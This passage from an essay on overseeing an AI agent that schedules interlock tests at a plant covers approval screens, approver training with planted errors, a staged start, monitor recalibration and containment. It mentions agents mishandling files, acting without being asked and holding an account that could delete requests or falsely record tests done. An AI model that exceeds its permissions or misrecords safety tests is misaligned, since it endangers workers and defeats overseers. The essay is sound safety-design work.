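*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because users had turned on automatic approval, but in 31 cases because the prompt showed a command without its effect. The plant's approval screen therefore shows the consequence, for example "This interlock will go 13 months without a test", and the last signed test record. The approver sees the agent's explanation only after looking at the record,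 because Carlucci and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can influence even a careful reviewer.

The plant also reduces the number of prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. But someone has to decide firmly which actions belong in each group. When Yan let participants set standing rules, they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and about 60 percent of the unrequested actions went through, a higher share than when they were prompted for every action. At the plant, the safety manager sets the rules, and approvers see only postponements and requests to take equipment out of service.

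### Training the approvers

Planners would need more training for this job than being shown which button to press. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were equally confident whether or not they caught the defects. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Supervisors can also focus too much on the agent's chosen path, as *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports of people watching agents use websites.

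The plant borrows two exercises from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). In one, each approver checks 20 requests for planted errors without knowing how many there are. Approvers have to name the record that would prove a request wrong, so rejecting everything earns no credit. In the other, they predict how the risks would shift after a change such as an untested model update, then compare their answers with an expert's. Every quarter, the approvers also schedule a week's tests by hand, in case the agent has to be switched off.

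### Open items and a staged start

The review ends with four open items. Three of them would make the start unsafe, so the company must close them first:

| Open item | Owner | Due | Needed before the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's account can delete requests and record tests as done | Software administrator | February 12 | Yes |
| The night shift can't disable the account | Operations manager | February 15 | Yes |
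| Two of six approvers failed the planted-error exercise | Training coordinator | February 19 | Yes |
| The monitor has few planted cases about contractors' notes | Safety engineer | April 1 | No, but the agent may not act on those notes until then |

Each item has one owner and a date, unlike the gap in technical support that Bayer's reviewers found. A safety engineer who did not work on the project confirms that the items are closed, by repeating the failed test in each case. The plant manager then authorises a start in four stages:

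1. For four weeks, the agent's submissions go to a holding queue, and planners compare them with their own.
2. At one plant, the agent submits up to 20 requests a day, and a planner reads them all the same day. It can suggest test dates but not change them.
3. After 600 submissions without a harmful one, it can change test dates, with a person approving each postponement. The upper limit for harmful requests is then 0.5 percent, but those 600 runs provide no evidence about rescheduling, so the count for test dates starts again from zero.
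4. Other plants join one at a time.

The agent goes back one stage if it takes a harmful action or goes a day without the monitor. Someone also needs to read the logs regularly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20 percent of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

### Does the comparison with process safety hold?

The main objection is that a model has no full specification to check it against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and address narrow-purpose systems. It also finds that new safety practices for advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management.

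The invented review avoids this problem by specifying the tool instead of the model. The company can list what the maintenance software will accept, even though nobody can list everything the model might write. This works because the agent can cause harm only through a few narrow functions. It would work much less well for an agent with a browser and a terminal, whose permitted actions are almost unlimited. For such an agent, the doubts of Carlucci and colleagues about hazard and operability studies matter more, and safety depends more on containment.

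Another difficulty is that a supplier can update a hosted model overnight, whereas a pump stays the same until someone replaces it. In a footnote to its comparison of its auto mode with OpenAI's equivalent, Anthropic warns that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results. A company can ask its supplier for a fixed version, but that version keeps its flaws, and the supplier may eventually withdraw it. The plant could also approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical software, and accept a new model if it passes the same tests with the same pass marks. It would still have to recalibrate the monitor, because Carlucci and colleagues found that a model upgrade can leave monitors set for the old model's behaviour.

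A company that adds a tool every week can't spend a month reviewing each one. Campos and colleagues suggest that AI developers do most of the analysis before a model is ready, so that only the measurements and a search for unexpected risks remain. A plant can likewise write its fault tests and planted cases once and rerun them for each change. It can also vary the depth of its reviews, with a full review for anything that affects interlocks and a one-day check for a new data source that the agent only reads.

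Grading can go wrong if the lowest grade means no safety check. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The usual method gave it no safety rating because the driver remains responsible for the car. But if its AI misjudged the road, the feature could switch on where the driver still needed to steer. A read-only data source at the plant could cause a similar problem if it listed interlock tests as complete when nobody had done them. Even the one-day check should therefore include feeding the agent false data from the new source to see whether it postpones a test.
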